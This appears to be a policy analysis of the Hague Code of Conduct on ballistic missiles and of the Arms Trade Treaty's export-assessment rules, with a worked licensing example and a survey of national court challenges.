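Maitre and Meyzonnade write that notifications have since become general practice for long-range missile tests and satellite launches. Outsiders cannot check this, because subscribers' notifications and declarations are confidential. The rate at which subscribers submit them is not public either, according to Brockmann and Héau in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook on events in 2022. There is also no official public count of notifications per year or of launches that subscribers failed to announce.

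In 2005 about a third of subscribers filed an annual declaration, and a few years later more than two thirds did. Maitre and Meyzonnade attribute the increase to a better website and to the "Nil Form", a simplified declaration that subscribers introduced in 2004. If the share were still two thirds today, about 48 of the 145 subscribers would not be filing.

Much of the improvement came from countries without ballistic missiles, so the higher rate means that more governments are submitting declarations but adds little to what is known about missile programmes. The declarations that matter most come from countries with missiles or space rockets. Maitre and Meyzonnade call these countries' implementation "perfectly satisfactory" but give no figure. A figure would help readers check that assessment, since the paper is part of a project that the EU funds to support the Code.

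Opinions also differ on how much the declarations contain. Speakers at a workshop in Vienna in February 2026 said the declarations offer more specific and detailed information than open sources, according to VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026). The Austrian foreign ministry and the Code's Uruguayan chair were among the hosts, so this was a friendly audience. The Code requires only an outline, and each government chooses whether to add more detail. Subscribers kept exchanging information, including about missile tests, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and this continuity is some evidence of the system's value.

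Because the reports are confidential, governments may disclose more to one another than they would to the public, and access to the website gives non-subscribers a reason to join. But embarrassment is the main penalty a politically binding code can impose, and it works poorly when only other governments know who has failed to report.

Brockmann and Héau suggest votes at the UN General Assembly as one limited indicator of support. Resolutions backing the Code have won between 158 and 176 votes since 2004, peaking in 2020. In 2022 the Central African Republic became the first subscriber to vote against one. The votes measure governments' approval of the Code in principle, and many come from countries with nothing to report.

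### Definitions, cruise missiles and Speier's criticism

In 2002 Richard Speier complained that the Code was weaker than the MTCR, partly because it does not define which ballistic missiles are "capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction". The drafters judged that using the MTCR's thresholds of 500 kg and 300 km was not politically feasible, and they expected any definition to start a long technical argument. They also worried that a detailed definition would become "a trap for the innocent and a signpost to the guilty", catching harmless rockets while showing other governments how to stay just below the limit.

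The omission leaves it unclear, as Ahlström notes, whether the Code covers sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere and can contribute to missile programmes. Two subscribers could launch the same type of sounding rocket, and one might announce the launch while the other honestly concluded that it had nothing to report. At the 2022 annual meeting, several states were still asking for definitions of the activities that require notification, but those attending did not agree on any.

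Bolton did not answer this criticism when he defended the low turnout. His closest reply to the comparison with the MTCR was to call the Code an addition to other tools, including the MTCR itself and missile defence. Van Diepen says the drafters saw it the same way.

That answer does not help with the missing definition, which makes the Code's own reporting duties harder to apply.

Speier also objected to the omission of cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under power and can carry nuclear weapons too. The drafters knew that cruise missiles and drones could deliver weapons of mass destruction, but feared that including them would delay the launch. The gap has grown since. Brockmann and Héau give figures for the number of states with each kind of missile:

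| States possessing | 2002 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 34 | At least 27 |
| Cruise missiles | 3 | At least 25 |

A subscriber can therefore test a nuclear-capable cruise missile without announcing it through the Code. The number of states with ballistic missiles has fallen, but this is not clear evidence of success, because many states were retiring old Soviet-era weapons and the number of different types in service has risen significantly.

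The Code does not provide for inspections to settle doubts about a declaration. Subscribers can raise concerns at the annual meeting. Several meetings have discussed North Korea's tests, although North Korea has never subscribed.

### The 2026 meeting and the EU's money

Subscribers can develop the Code at their annual meetings in Vienna, where those present decide by consensus. NTI counts 67 delegations at the 2014 meeting and 63 in 2015, about half of the subscribers at the time. The consensus rule makes the text hard to change, even for the governments that wrote it. Proposals to add cruise missiles, for example, would need Russia's consent if it attended.

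The 2022 meeting ended a day early because subscribers could not agree on whether their customary public statement should mention the invasion of Ukraine. They did agree on a statement at the meeting on 28 and 29 May 2026. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026), subscribers used it to express concern about the spread and use of ballistic missiles in "multiple conflicts". The EU condemned Russia's missile strikes on Ukraine in a separate statement.

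Jordan took over the chair from Uruguay at the 2026 meeting, with Ghana due to follow. For the first time, the outgoing, current and next chairs formed a "troika" to provide some continuity between one-year terms. The main ideas for developing the Code were modest. The European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (2026) proposed more work on the proliferation risks of space technology and offered support for informal talks between annual meetings. It also asked all UN members to vote for the next resolution on the Code, at the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

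The EU has funded support for the Code since 2008. Its sixth funding decision, in December 2025, provides just over €1 million, and the previous one provided about the same for 2023 to 2025. EU funding pays for seminars, research, and expert visits to countries that have not joined, and it helped rebuild the Code's website in 2021.

The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a French research institute, runs the programme and has published much of the detailed research on the Code, including Van Diepen's history. The funding has not prevented criticism of the Code. Smith says in a paper in the same series that it has fallen short of its founders' hopes.

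## Space launchers and other reasons for staying outside the Hague Code

About fifty UN members have not joined the Hague Code, despite the EU's seminars and expert visits. The Code had 143 subscribers in September 2021, and only two more countries have joined in the five years since. Qatar appears to have been the last, in March 2024. China, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, which all have ballistic missiles, remain outside. So do Brazil and Indonesia, which have programmes that could give them their own satellite launchers.

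These governments have different objections, some of which conflict. According to Ahlström, some delegations at the Madrid meeting in June 2002 found the draft's transparency section too intrusive, while others found it too weak because it did not require countries to disclose the missiles they already had.

### How a satellite launcher resembles a missile

A space launch vehicle and a long-range ballistic missile work the same way for the first few minutes of flight. Each carries fuel and an oxidizer, which lets the fuel burn without air, and accelerates a payload to very high speed. When the engines stop, the payload coasts into orbit or down to a target.

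Space launchers and long-range missiles also reach similar speeds. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.7 km per second. A warhead needs about 7 km per second to reach a target 10,000 km away, but only about 3 km per second to reach one 1,000 km away. A country that can put a satellite into orbit has therefore mastered most of the propulsion it would need for a long-range missile, although a rocket designed for small satellites may not be powerful enough to carry a heavy warhead that far.

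Ballistic missiles and satellite launchers differ mainly in what happens after the engines stop and in how quickly they must be ready to launch. A missile's warhead has to survive the heat of re-entry and come down near its target, while a satellite stays in orbit. Armed forces also want to fire at short notice, preferably from a truck or a silo that an enemy cannot easily destroy, whereas a satellite company can wait days for better weather. The owner of a satellite launcher would therefore have more to develop before it had a finished weapon, but less than a country starting from nothing.

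*The HCoC and Space* (Barré and Maitre, 2021) describes three other ways of telling the two apart, all of which have become less useful.

| Clue | Typical launcher | Typical missile | Recent exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Large liquid-fuel stages | Smaller solid-fuel rockets | North Korea's liquid-fuel intercontinental missiles |
| Production | To order | In series | Electron, a small launcher that the company Rocket Lab makes in series in New Zealand |
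| Preparation | Long, at a fixed site | Short | Iran's Safir launcher, which uses the same mobile launch vehicle as two Iranian missiles |

Fuel type was never a dependable clue, since many Soviet intercontinental missiles burned liquid fuel. The other two clues have weakened as companies build smaller and cheaper launchers. The launch site may not help either. Speakers at a Vienna event in May 2026 said that commercial rockets and intercontinental missiles now regularly lift off from the same facilities within hours of each other, according to VCDNP (2026).

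These similarities are why the Code covers satellite launches as well as missile tests. They also give suppliers a reason to refuse to sell rocket technology, and the peaceful-use objection concerns such refusals.

### The fear for civil space programmes

India's foreign ministry said in November 2002 that the Code failed to make a "proper distinction" between developing missiles and developing space launchers. India had made the same point throughout the consultations. It expected that a text that equated the two technologies would make other countries less willing to cooperate on civilian projects. Brazil had similar concerns. At the Paris meeting in February 2002, several delegations had asked for stronger language on the right to use space peacefully.

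The Code bans neither missiles nor launchers. Its principles state that countries should not be excluded from the peaceful benefits of space, but must not contribute to the spread of missiles in pursuing them. The reporting duties do not restrict what a subscriber may build. South Korea and New Zealand, both subscribers, acquired a launch capability after 2002.

The only provision that directly affects cooperation is the promise to exercise "the necessary vigilance" when helping another country's launch programme. The drafters dropped the passage on "similarities" and, as Kerr reported, specified that the missile declarations concern missiles "capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction". But they kept the vigilance promise, so India and Brazil did not get the change that mattered most to them.

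Staying outside the Code does not help a country avoid this provision, because the promise is made by the country supplying the help. Suppose a Brazilian rocket maker wants a guidance unit from a German firm. Germany is a subscriber, so its government has promised to be vigilant about the sale whether or not Brazil has joined. If Brazil subscribed, it would commit to reporting its own launches and being careful about its own exports. It would not face any more suspicion, and its launch notices might reassure a nervous supplier.

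Cooperation with Brazil has continued. In a December 2022 paper on Latin America, Héau and Maitre describe a small satellite launcher that Brazil was developing with Germany. One joint project cannot show that the Code has never discouraged a supplier, since governments rarely publicize decisions not to help. But German officials deciding on rocket technology must also apply the MTCR's much stricter guidelines, so it would be hard to blame the Code for a refusal.

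Brazil's history also supports the drafters' caution. In the 1980s and 1990s Brazilian firms developed two families of ballistic missiles from the country's Sonda sounding rockets. Brazil later gave up the missiles and concentrated on space, partly because Western suppliers refused to provide key technology, but also because industrial partners were unreliable and relations with Argentina had improved. But a Brazilian official could reasonably conclude from the same history that suppliers withhold rocket technology when they suspect a military purpose.

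The objection therefore has weak support in the Code's text, but it is an understandable response to how suppliers behave. Ahlström points out that most arms-control agreements restrict the military uses of a technology and promise help with the peaceful ones. The Code lost its promise of help when France removed the section on cooperation, which left countries with space ambitions facing the vigilance provision with nothing in return.

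### Why India joined in 2016

India subscribed to the Code in June 2016, although its wording on space launchers had not changed since 2002. India joined the MTCR later that month and the Wassenaar Arrangement the following year. The timing suggests that it subscribed mainly to improve its standing with the supplier clubs. Joining the MTCR required the consent of all 34 countries then in it, and 33 of them subscribed to the Code. Subscribing was an easy way to show them that India accepted the same restraint.

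India also had less to fear from cautious suppliers than it had in 2002. By 2016 it was launching its own and other countries' satellites on Indian rockets, and in 2014 it had put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars. Because it built its own launchers, it could more easily accept a code that might make foreign help harder to get.

If this explanation is right, India still largely objected to the Code but decided that a seat in the MTCR mattered more. The same incentive cannot work on Brazil, which has been in the MTCR since 1995. It would also do little to persuade China or Pakistan, because the members are unlikely to agree to admit either.

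### Where Brazil and Indonesia stand

Brazil is the only MTCR member outside the Code, but it has voted for most of the General Assembly's resolutions supporting the Code, as have Mexico and Bolivia, according to Héau and Maitre. Those three and Cuba were the only countries among Latin America's 19 that had not subscribed by December 2022.

Besides their concerns about space, these states disliked that the Code came from outside the United Nations and thought it did too little for nuclear disarmament. The disarmament complaint goes back to the Paris meeting, where some delegations said the draft's weak promise on disarmament divided the world into "haves" and "have-nots", as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

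Héau and Maitre, who write for the EU-funded programme that promotes the Code, answer that a modest first step is compatible with a larger disarmament agenda. This is true, but it gives Brazil or Mexico little reason to join. Neither has a missile force to declare, and both can support the Code in a UN vote every two years without accepting its duties.

Indonesia has not subscribed to the Code. Like Brazil and Iran, it explained its vote on the 2024 resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In August 2026 it supported the US-led call for advance notice of long-range launches, so it endorses the practice without promising to follow it through the Code.

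### China, Israel and compulsory reports

According to Ahlström, China stayed out in 2002 because the drafters refused to make the transparency measures voluntary. Israel objected to the same measures, saying that the Code would "harm its national security" and did not suit the political reality in the Middle East.

The measures are nearly voluntary in practice, since the Code leaves the detail to each government and has no penalties. But a subscriber that conceals a missile test breaks a public promise that a non-subscriber never made. That may be reason enough to stay out for a country that wants to choose when to disclose something.

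China has a bilateral agreement with Russia to share launch data, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, so it does not reject all such exchanges. In a bilateral agreement, each side knows what it gets in return and who receives its information. Under the Code, China would inform more than 140 governments, most of which have no missile tests of their own to report.

Israel would have the additional difficulty of writing a declaration about missiles that could carry nuclear weapons when it neither confirms nor denies having them. It could submit a very general outline, but even its choice of which missiles to include might reveal more than its government wants to.

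The Code's supporters reply that advance notice of a launch does not harm national security and can improve it, an argument speakers repeated at the Vienna event in May 2026. The argument is persuasive for tests that foreign satellites and radars would detect anyway, because the notice reveals little and lowers the risk of a false alarm. It is less so for the annual policy declaration, which covers information that radar cannot detect.

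### Pakistan's objections and the case for the United Nations

Pakistan refused to join the Code in 2002, objecting that it covered ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles. A Pakistani official also called the negotiation "discriminatory" and told Kerr that the text ignored his country's security concerns. Pakistan wanted to deal with the matter in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

The Code does leave out cruise missiles, as Pakistan complains, and Richard Speier criticized the same gap from the opposite side of the argument. But the gap probably does not explain Pakistan's refusal by itself, because the agreement Pakistan and India signed in 2005 to warn each other of missile tests also covers only ballistic missiles. Pakistan negotiated that agreement as one of two equal parties, which it could not do with the Code, so its complaint about the process seems more serious.

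A Danish official told Kerr that the EU had worked outside the UN because the UN's procedures were too slow and cumbersome. Events since then have mostly supported his view. A UN expert panel reported in July 2002 that there were no universally accepted norms on missiles, and the General Assembly responded by asking for another report. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

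Some of the Code's supporters, however, have resisted the UN's own work on missiles. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a decision under its separate agenda item on missiles by 163 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions. In the First Committee, the six countries that voted against the decision were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Ukraine and the United States, all of which except Israel subscribe to the Code. Governments that would prefer a UN negotiation can therefore point out that several subscribers are not neutral about where the talks take place.

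### Regional security in the Middle East

The Middle East has the lowest proportion of subscribers of any region. Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) counts 15 countries there, of which only Iraq, Jordan, Qatar and Türkiye have joined. At least ten of the 15 have ballistic missiles, but only Qatar and Türkiye among those ten subscribe, so the Code provides no information from the other eight. By some estimates, 90 per cent of the ballistic missiles used in combat between 1945 and 2017 were fired in this region.

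Governments there have reason to hesitate, because a country that subscribes has to describe its missile policy and announce its tests, while its rivals and the armed groups they supply can remain silent. Iran has even more reason, because it relies on missiles to make up for an ageing air force and to deter Israel and the United States, which have stronger conventional forces and nuclear weapons. Even a loose promise of "maximum possible restraint" applies to the weapons Iran depends on most. Iran attended the Paris meeting in 2002 but not the one in Madrid, and North Korea and Syria declined to go to Madrid.

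The French institute's report answers that the declarations are so limited that filing them alone would be little burden, and that the four subscribers face the same regional conditions as their neighbours. It also argues that armed groups are a problem for every non-proliferation agreement and so are no reason to reject this one. The point about the burden is fair, but a declaration that reveals little will not reassure a rival much. The four subscribers are not a close comparison for Iran or Israel, since neither Iraq nor Jordan is on the report's list of countries with ballistic missiles, and Türkiye is in NATO.

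Several of the region's governments have also stayed out of stricter agreements, including one or more of the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Long-running efforts to create a regional zone free of all such weapons have failed. Unlike the zones in other regions, the proposed zone would also cover "means of delivery". Better wording in a missile code is unlikely to persuade a government to join if it will not accept limits on the weapons themselves.

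### The vote of December 2024

Most governments outside the Code are nonetheless willing to endorse it. On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its latest resolution on the Code by 172 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. Even if all 145 subscribers voted in favour, at least 27 of the yes votes came from non-subscribers, more than half of the countries outside the Code.

Iran cast the only vote against the draft in the First Committee, where 167 countries supported it and 11 abstained, according to the United Nations' *In 79 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts*. A second country voted no in the full Assembly. Reaching Critical Will lists Russia, the EU and Austria as having explained their positions there. Russia subscribes to the Code, but such statements can record reservations as well as support, so subscribers may not all agree about it.

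The Assembly's repeated votes to endorse the Code partly address the complaint that it came from outside the UN. Two UN expert groups, reporting in 2013 and 2024, also acknowledged its role in the absence of a broader missile agreement. But endorsement does not give countries a say over the text, which is what the critics wanted in 2002, or make them report launches.

The Assembly votes on the Code every two years, and the next vote is due in the session that opened in September 2026. That vote will be the first since China's missile test in the Pacific.

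### China's test in the Pacific

In July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched ballistic missile over the Pacific. It came down about 300 km east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by the EU consortium. China temporarily restricted shipping and aircraft around the test area. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* reports that China told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea several hours beforehand.

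Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed they had received notice but expressed concern about the test. The US State Department complained that the warning came too late and contained too little detail. A subscriber to the Code would have had to notify all other subscribers, but could have done so just as late without breaking the Code.

On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments responded with a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament. They asked all countries that launch intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles or space rockets to warn affected states at least 24 hours in advance. They also asked for clear notices to pilots and sailors, including for the area where a missile is expected to land. This request goes beyond what the Code requires.

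The governments mentioned the Code as one available mechanism but did not insist that China join it. They called for participation in "arrangements" for giving notice, which could include a bilateral or regional agreement. This was sensible, because China has refused the Code's transparency measures since 2002. The governments also argued that such notices would not limit any country's military development.

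China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political". He said that China had provided some notifications voluntarily, that doing so did not oblige it to continue, and that the Code did not apply to it. He also criticized the United States' own notification record. His position was close to the one China took in 2002.

The list of signatories partly supports him. All 41 are subscribers, so they were asking China to do something most of them had already promised to do or would never need to do. No African or Latin American government signed, and neither did Russia or India, two subscribers with long-range missiles. Indonesia's support is harder for China to dismiss, because Indonesia is neither a subscriber nor a US ally.

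Robert Underwood, director of the Pacific Center for Island Security, a think tank, told Newsweek that, unlike the Chinese missile, American test missiles fly from the US West Coast to the Marshall Islands without crossing island states. The Marshall Islands signed the statement. A few hours' notice may not be enough for people living under a flight path to warn every fishing boat and aircraft in the area, whatever agreements the launching country has joined.

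## How the Arms Trade Treaty decides whether an export may go ahead

The Hague Code calls on governments to tell one another about their own missiles. The ATT is more demanding because it can require a government to refuse a sale that its own arms industry wants to make. The government first checks the sale against Article 6, which forbids some transfers outright. If the sale passes, Article 7 requires the government to assess the harm the arms could do and to refuse the sale if an "overriding risk" remains.

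Articles 6 and 7 both cover complete weapons, ammunition, and parts and components. Article 6 applies to every kind of transfer, including imports, transit and brokering, while Article 7 applies only to exports.

### Transfers that Article 6 forbids

Article 6(1) forbids a transfer that would violate binding measures of the UN Security Council, which are mainly arms embargoes but also include sanctions on a named person or company. Article 6(2) forbids a transfer that would break another international agreement the state has joined. For example, a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may not authorize a shipment of cluster shells.

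Article 6(3) is harder to apply. It forbids a transfer if the government has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilians. Neither the benefits of the sale nor the buyer's promises can override this ban.

Governments disagree about whether the treaty requires actual knowledge or whether constructive knowledge is enough. Suppose a public UN report describes an army's massacres, but the licensing office has never opened it. The office would not have actual knowledge of the massacres, but it would have constructive knowledge because it should have read the report.

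The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, favours the constructive standard. It says a government should refuse an export when information it holds or could reasonably obtain gives it "substantial grounds to believe" the arms would be used in these crimes. Most of the governments that explained their practice for the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) also use a constructive standard, but only 20 States Parties replied. Other participants in the group's discussions said the treaty requires at least actual knowledge.

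The ICRC's reading seems better, since a rule based on actual knowledge would give governments a reason not to investigate. The question is largely settled for genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide if it should normally have been aware of a serious danger of one, even if it was not certain that one was coming.

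Even on this reading, the government must have grounds to expect that the arms *would* be used in the crimes. That is hard to establish in advance for a single consignment, so most contested cases are probably decided under Article 7.

### The export assessment and "overriding" risk

Under Article 7(1), the exporting government assesses whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It also assesses whether somebody could use them to commit or facilitate:

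- a serious violation of international humanitarian law, meaning the laws of war
- a serious violation of international human rights law
- an offence under a terrorism treaty that the exporting state has joined
- an offence under a treaty on transnational organized crime that the exporting state has joined

"Could" sets a much lower threshold than the "would" of Article 6(3). "Facilitate" is also broad. Some governments consider that a weapon facilitates abuses when it makes them easier by intimidating people, even if nobody fires it.

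In practice, officials usually look at the recipient country's general record, then at the particular weapon, the unit that will receive it and how the weapon is likely to be used. They draw on information from embassies, intelligence services, UN inquiries and non-governmental organizations. A decision commonly takes 60 to 90 days, and a sensitive one can take six months or more.

The government must then consider whether anything could reduce the risks it has found. The buyer might promise to use the arms only for a stated purpose or accept visits after delivery, and the exporting country might train the buyer's soldiers in the laws of war. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy found that governments rarely use measures aimed specifically at Article 7's harms, because they lack the resources. Training may have no visible effect until long after the arms arrive.

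Some governments told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that their own thorough checks count as mitigation. This is doubtful, since a careful assessment measures a risk without reducing it.

Under Article 7(3), the government must refuse the export if there is still an "overriding risk" of any of the harms. The treaty does not define "overriding". Some governments read it as "substantial", "clear" or "high". Others ask whether the harm is "more likely than not" even after mitigation, and some consider a risk overriding if mitigation cannot reduce it enough.

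"Overriding" could also describe only risks that outweigh the good the arms would do. Article 7(1) gives this reading some support because it requires states to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace or undermine it. But Article 7(3) refers to a risk of "any" of the negative consequences, which suggests that a probable war crime is enough for a refusal, even if the sale might improve regional stability.

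The choice of reading can decide a case. If officials put the chance of a serious violation at 30 per cent after mitigation, a government that asks whether harm is more likely than not would approve the export, while one that refuses substantial risks might well reject it. A government that weighs the risk against the expected benefits could approve a sale even with a 60 per cent chance of a violation if it thought the buyer's defeat would be worse.

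### Gender-based violence

Article 7(4) requires the exporting government to consider the risk that someone will use the arms to commit or facilitate serious gender-based violence, or serious violence against women and children. Gender-based violence is violence against people because of their sex or the roles society assigns them. It is not always sexual, and the victims can be men. In some wars, armed groups have killed men of military age to keep them from fighting.

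Article 7(4), which covers gender-based violence, has no refusal rule of its own. The duty to refuse an export under Article 7(3) applies only to the harms listed in Article 7(1), so a risk of gender-based violence leads to a refusal only if the violence is also one of those harms. It often is, because rape and unlawful killing can be serious violations of human rights law or the laws of war.

At their August 2026 conference, the States Parties endorsed voluntary guidance on Article 7(4), which appears in the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). It asks officials to:

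1. identify which of these kinds of violence are prevalent in the recipient country
2. determine whether they are serious
3. determine whether the recipient state is taking effective action to prevent them
4. assess the potential that the arms could be used to commit or facilitate them
5. identify whether mitigation would significantly reduce the risk
6. determine whether an overriding risk remains

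The guidance began as a proposal by Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns for stricter arms transfer controls. The original version had officials decide whether the risk was overriding before they considered mitigation. The working group reversed the order to match the treaty.

Control Arms' *Incorporating GBV into Conventional Arms Export Risk Assessments* (2025) described the threshold for a "serious" violation as low. The endorsed text leaves out that description and calls for careful, case-by-case judgement. It adds that even a small number of victims can suffer serious harm, so an official cannot dismiss a risk just because the abuses are not widespread.

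### Diversion, and the duties of other states

Arms can also do harm after they leave the buyer's hands, so Article 11 requires an exporting government to assess the risk of diversion and consider ways to reduce it, including refusing the export. But it sets no level of risk at which the government must refuse. Its wording also covers only the weapons listed in Article 2, not ammunition. A government that expects a buyer to lose ammunition to a criminal gang must still consider this under Article 7, because the gang could use it to cause the harms listed there.

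Traffickers commonly use shell companies, forged papers and routes through countries with weak controls. No single government is likely to see the whole pattern, so Article 11 also requires exporting, importing and transit states to exchange information where feasible and where their laws allow. States Parties and signatories discuss real cases in a Diversion Information Exchange Forum. The forum held its seventh meeting in 2026, and the ATT Secretariat reports that the conference asked governments to help their enforcement officials attend.

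Importing, transit and brokering states have lighter duties than exporters. They must obey Article 6, so a government may not let a cargo through its port if it knows the arms would be used in a massacre. They do not have to carry out an export assessment, although some choose to apply it to transit and brokering. An importing state must also have measures to supply information for the exporter's assessment on request, subject to its own laws.

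The treaty does not define brokering, which generally means arranging an arms deal between other parties. Suppose a broker living in one country arranges for a second country to sell rifles to a third. The rifles never enter the broker's country, but if that country is a State Party, it must still apply Article 6 to brokering under its jurisdiction.

National law determines how far that jurisdiction reaches. Canada also regulates brokering abroad, whereas Liberia regulates it only on its own territory, so a broker there could avoid the rules by negotiating from elsewhere. Many States Parties have no brokering controls, according to Control Arms (2026). The August conference called on every State Party to regulate brokers.

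### A request for artillery shells

Suppose a firm in a State Party wants to sell 20,000 artillery shells to a government fighting insurgents who hold several towns. A UN inquiry has recorded that the army shelled markets in those towns five times in the past year, killing 120 civilians. The army says it was aiming at insurgents each time. Two officials, both honest and well informed, assess the application.

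They agree on the simplest checks. Article 6(1) does not prohibit the sale, because the Security Council has embargoed the insurgents but not the government. Article 6(2) does not prohibit it either, because these are ordinary explosive shells, which no treaty bans.

In applying Article 6(3), the officials disagree about whether the army directed its attacks against civilians. Both have read the inquiry's report, so the dispute about constructive knowledge hardly matters here. International case law generally requires that civilians were the intended primary target, but in some circumstances a court may infer this from indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks. The first official thinks five market attacks in a year come close to showing intent, while the second thinks the army fired carelessly at real military targets.

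Article 6(3) covers "other war crimes" only if a treaty that the exporting state has joined defines them as such. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, lists disproportionate attacks as a war crime only in wars between states. The second official therefore has a reasonable legal argument that careless shelling in a civil war falls outside the prohibition. The first official is not certain enough that these particular shells would be used against civilians, so the application goes on to Article 7.

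Careless shelling does count under Article 7, which covers serious violations of the laws of war, including those in civil wars. Both officials accept that the army could use the shells this way. To judge how likely that is, they ask which brigade will receive the shells, whether that brigade fired on the markets, and whether the army has changed its firing rules or punished anyone. They also have to judge whether the shells would help end the war or prolong it.

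The inquiry also found that soldiers raped residents after capturing one town. The first official argues that the shells would facilitate such attacks, because the army uses artillery to drive out the defenders before its soldiers enter. The second thinks the connection is too remote. States Parties differ on how closely the exported arms must be linked to the harm.

The insurgents have captured two army depots and could turn stolen shells into roadside bombs. The buyer offers to guard its depots better and let inspectors count the remaining stock. Inspections may help prevent theft, but a count will not show where the army fired the shells it has used. The exporting government could instead deliver 2,000 shells at a time and stop if the army hits another market. The second official thinks this would restrain the army, but the first doubts that an exporter would cut off a customer during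 a war.

After considering all this, the first official puts the chance of a serious violation at 60 per cent and the second at 30 per cent. If their government reads "overriding" as "more likely than not", the first would refuse the licence and the second would grant it. If it refuses whenever the risk is substantial, both might refuse, even though they disagree about the evidence. Officials from different governments can also reach different decisions on evidence they agree about, because their governments read the treaty differently.

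The treaty sets a minimum standard, and some States Parties go further. Some would have rejected the application because they refuse all exports to countries in an armed conflict, with exceptions for cases such as self-defence. By March 2019, 58 States Parties had published initial reports on how they apply the treaty, and 47 per cent of them used criteria beyond those in the treaty.

If the government grants the licence and the army then shells a hospital, Article 7(7) only encourages the government to reassess the licence. Control Arms argues that the common practice of issuing open-ended licences is inconsistent with this provision. The word "encouraged" makes that hard to defend as a strict legal claim, but it is a good practical argument, because officials have to look at the evidence again when a licence expires and needs renewing.

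### The same decision under Wassenaar and EU rules

Wassenaar members exchange information and best practices. Their guidance covers many of the same questions about a buyer as the Arms Trade Treaty, but members have no duty to refuse a sale based on the answers.

EU members assess arms exports against eight criteria in a legally binding Common Position. A non-binding User's Guide explains how to interpret the criteria. The EU revised both documents in 2025.

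| | ATT | Wassenaar Arrangement | EU Common Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Political commitment | Binding |
| Test for an arms export | Articles 6 and 7 | Non-binding questions | Eight criteria |
| Risk that requires refusal | "Overriding" | None set | "Clear" |
| Refusals of arms exports | No duty to notify other members | No set procedure for notifying | Members consult and share a confidential database |

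A Wassenaar member that has not joined the ATT could approve the sale of the shells without breaking either arrangement's rules, although its national law might forbid it. Most Wassenaar members have joined the ATT, however, and the treaty's test also binds many states outside Wassenaar, including China.

EU governments generally treat "clear risk" as broadly equivalent to "overriding risk", although it sounds like a lower threshold. How they read "overriding" matters less, because they must refuse an export that meets the "clear risk" test even if another State Party would not call the risk overriding. The EU's consultations also help to prevent undercutting, whereas a State Party to the ATT may never hear that another has refused the same sale. Each EU member still makes its own licensing decisions, so consultation does not guarantee a common answer.

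### Who judges the exporter

Each State Party decides for itself whether a sale passes the test. Civil servants usually write the assessment, and a minister or a committee of ministries often makes the final decision. The Conference of States Parties meets every year to review how the treaty is working, and can discuss its interpretation, recommend improvements and consider amendments. It has no power under the treaty to review individual licences or punish members, and no other international body has been set up to do so.

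It makes sense to leave the decision to the exporting government, which often holds intelligence about the buyer that it would not show to an international panel and can respond more quickly when a war changes. A small country that exports few arms can also use a simpler system than a major producer. Many governments would probably have refused to join a treaty that let other states veto their arms sales.

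The main objection is that the exporting government may gain money, jobs and influence from a sale, yet it also decides how to interpret "overriding". The treaty does not require it to publish its reasons. If the government in the example approves the shells, outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted the second official's honest assessment or wanted the contract.

The other members do little when someone raises a concern, as arms transfers to Sudan showed. During preparations for the 2026 conference, the Egyptian organization Maat for Peace called for stricter risk assessments of exports bound for Sudan. According to Control Arms, which also raised the conflict, delegations expressed concern but committed to no follow-up. Members could have asked the exporting governments to explain their decisions, although the conference could not have cancelled a licence.

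Governments could make their judgements about their own exports more credible without giving up control of licensing. At the March 2026 meeting of the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, some delegations proposed indicators to track whether each State Party has a risk assessment system, documents its decisions and identifies high-risk transfers for closer scrutiny. These would show whether a government had followed a proper procedure, but not whether it had made the right decision.

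For now, national courts are the only outside check with power over a licence. Some countries treat arms exports as political decisions that no court may review. Others let a rejected exporter sue, and some also let campaign groups challenge decisions. Even then, judges often consider only whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, and the decisions of both officials in the example might pass that test.

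## Court challenges to arms exports in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

A campaign group that believes its government has broken the ATT usually has to take the complaint to a national court, which must first decide whether the treaty is part of the law it applies. British and Dutch courts answer that question differently.

Ministers can commit the United Kingdom to a treaty, but only Parliament can change domestic law, and it has never written the ATT into British law. The Export Control Act 2002 obliges the government to publish guidance on licensing and to take account of it. The current version, the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria of December 2021, has eight criteria. The first rules out licences inconsistent with the ATT. The second rules out a licence if there is a "clear risk" that somebody might use the goods to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international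 humanitarian law. A campaign group can therefore invoke the treaty indirectly by asking a court to review whether a minister followed the criteria.

In the Netherlands, a binding decree on strategic goods forbids granting a licence that would conflict with international obligations. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) counts the ATT and the EU's Common Position on arms exports among those obligations and treats both as part of the Dutch legal system.

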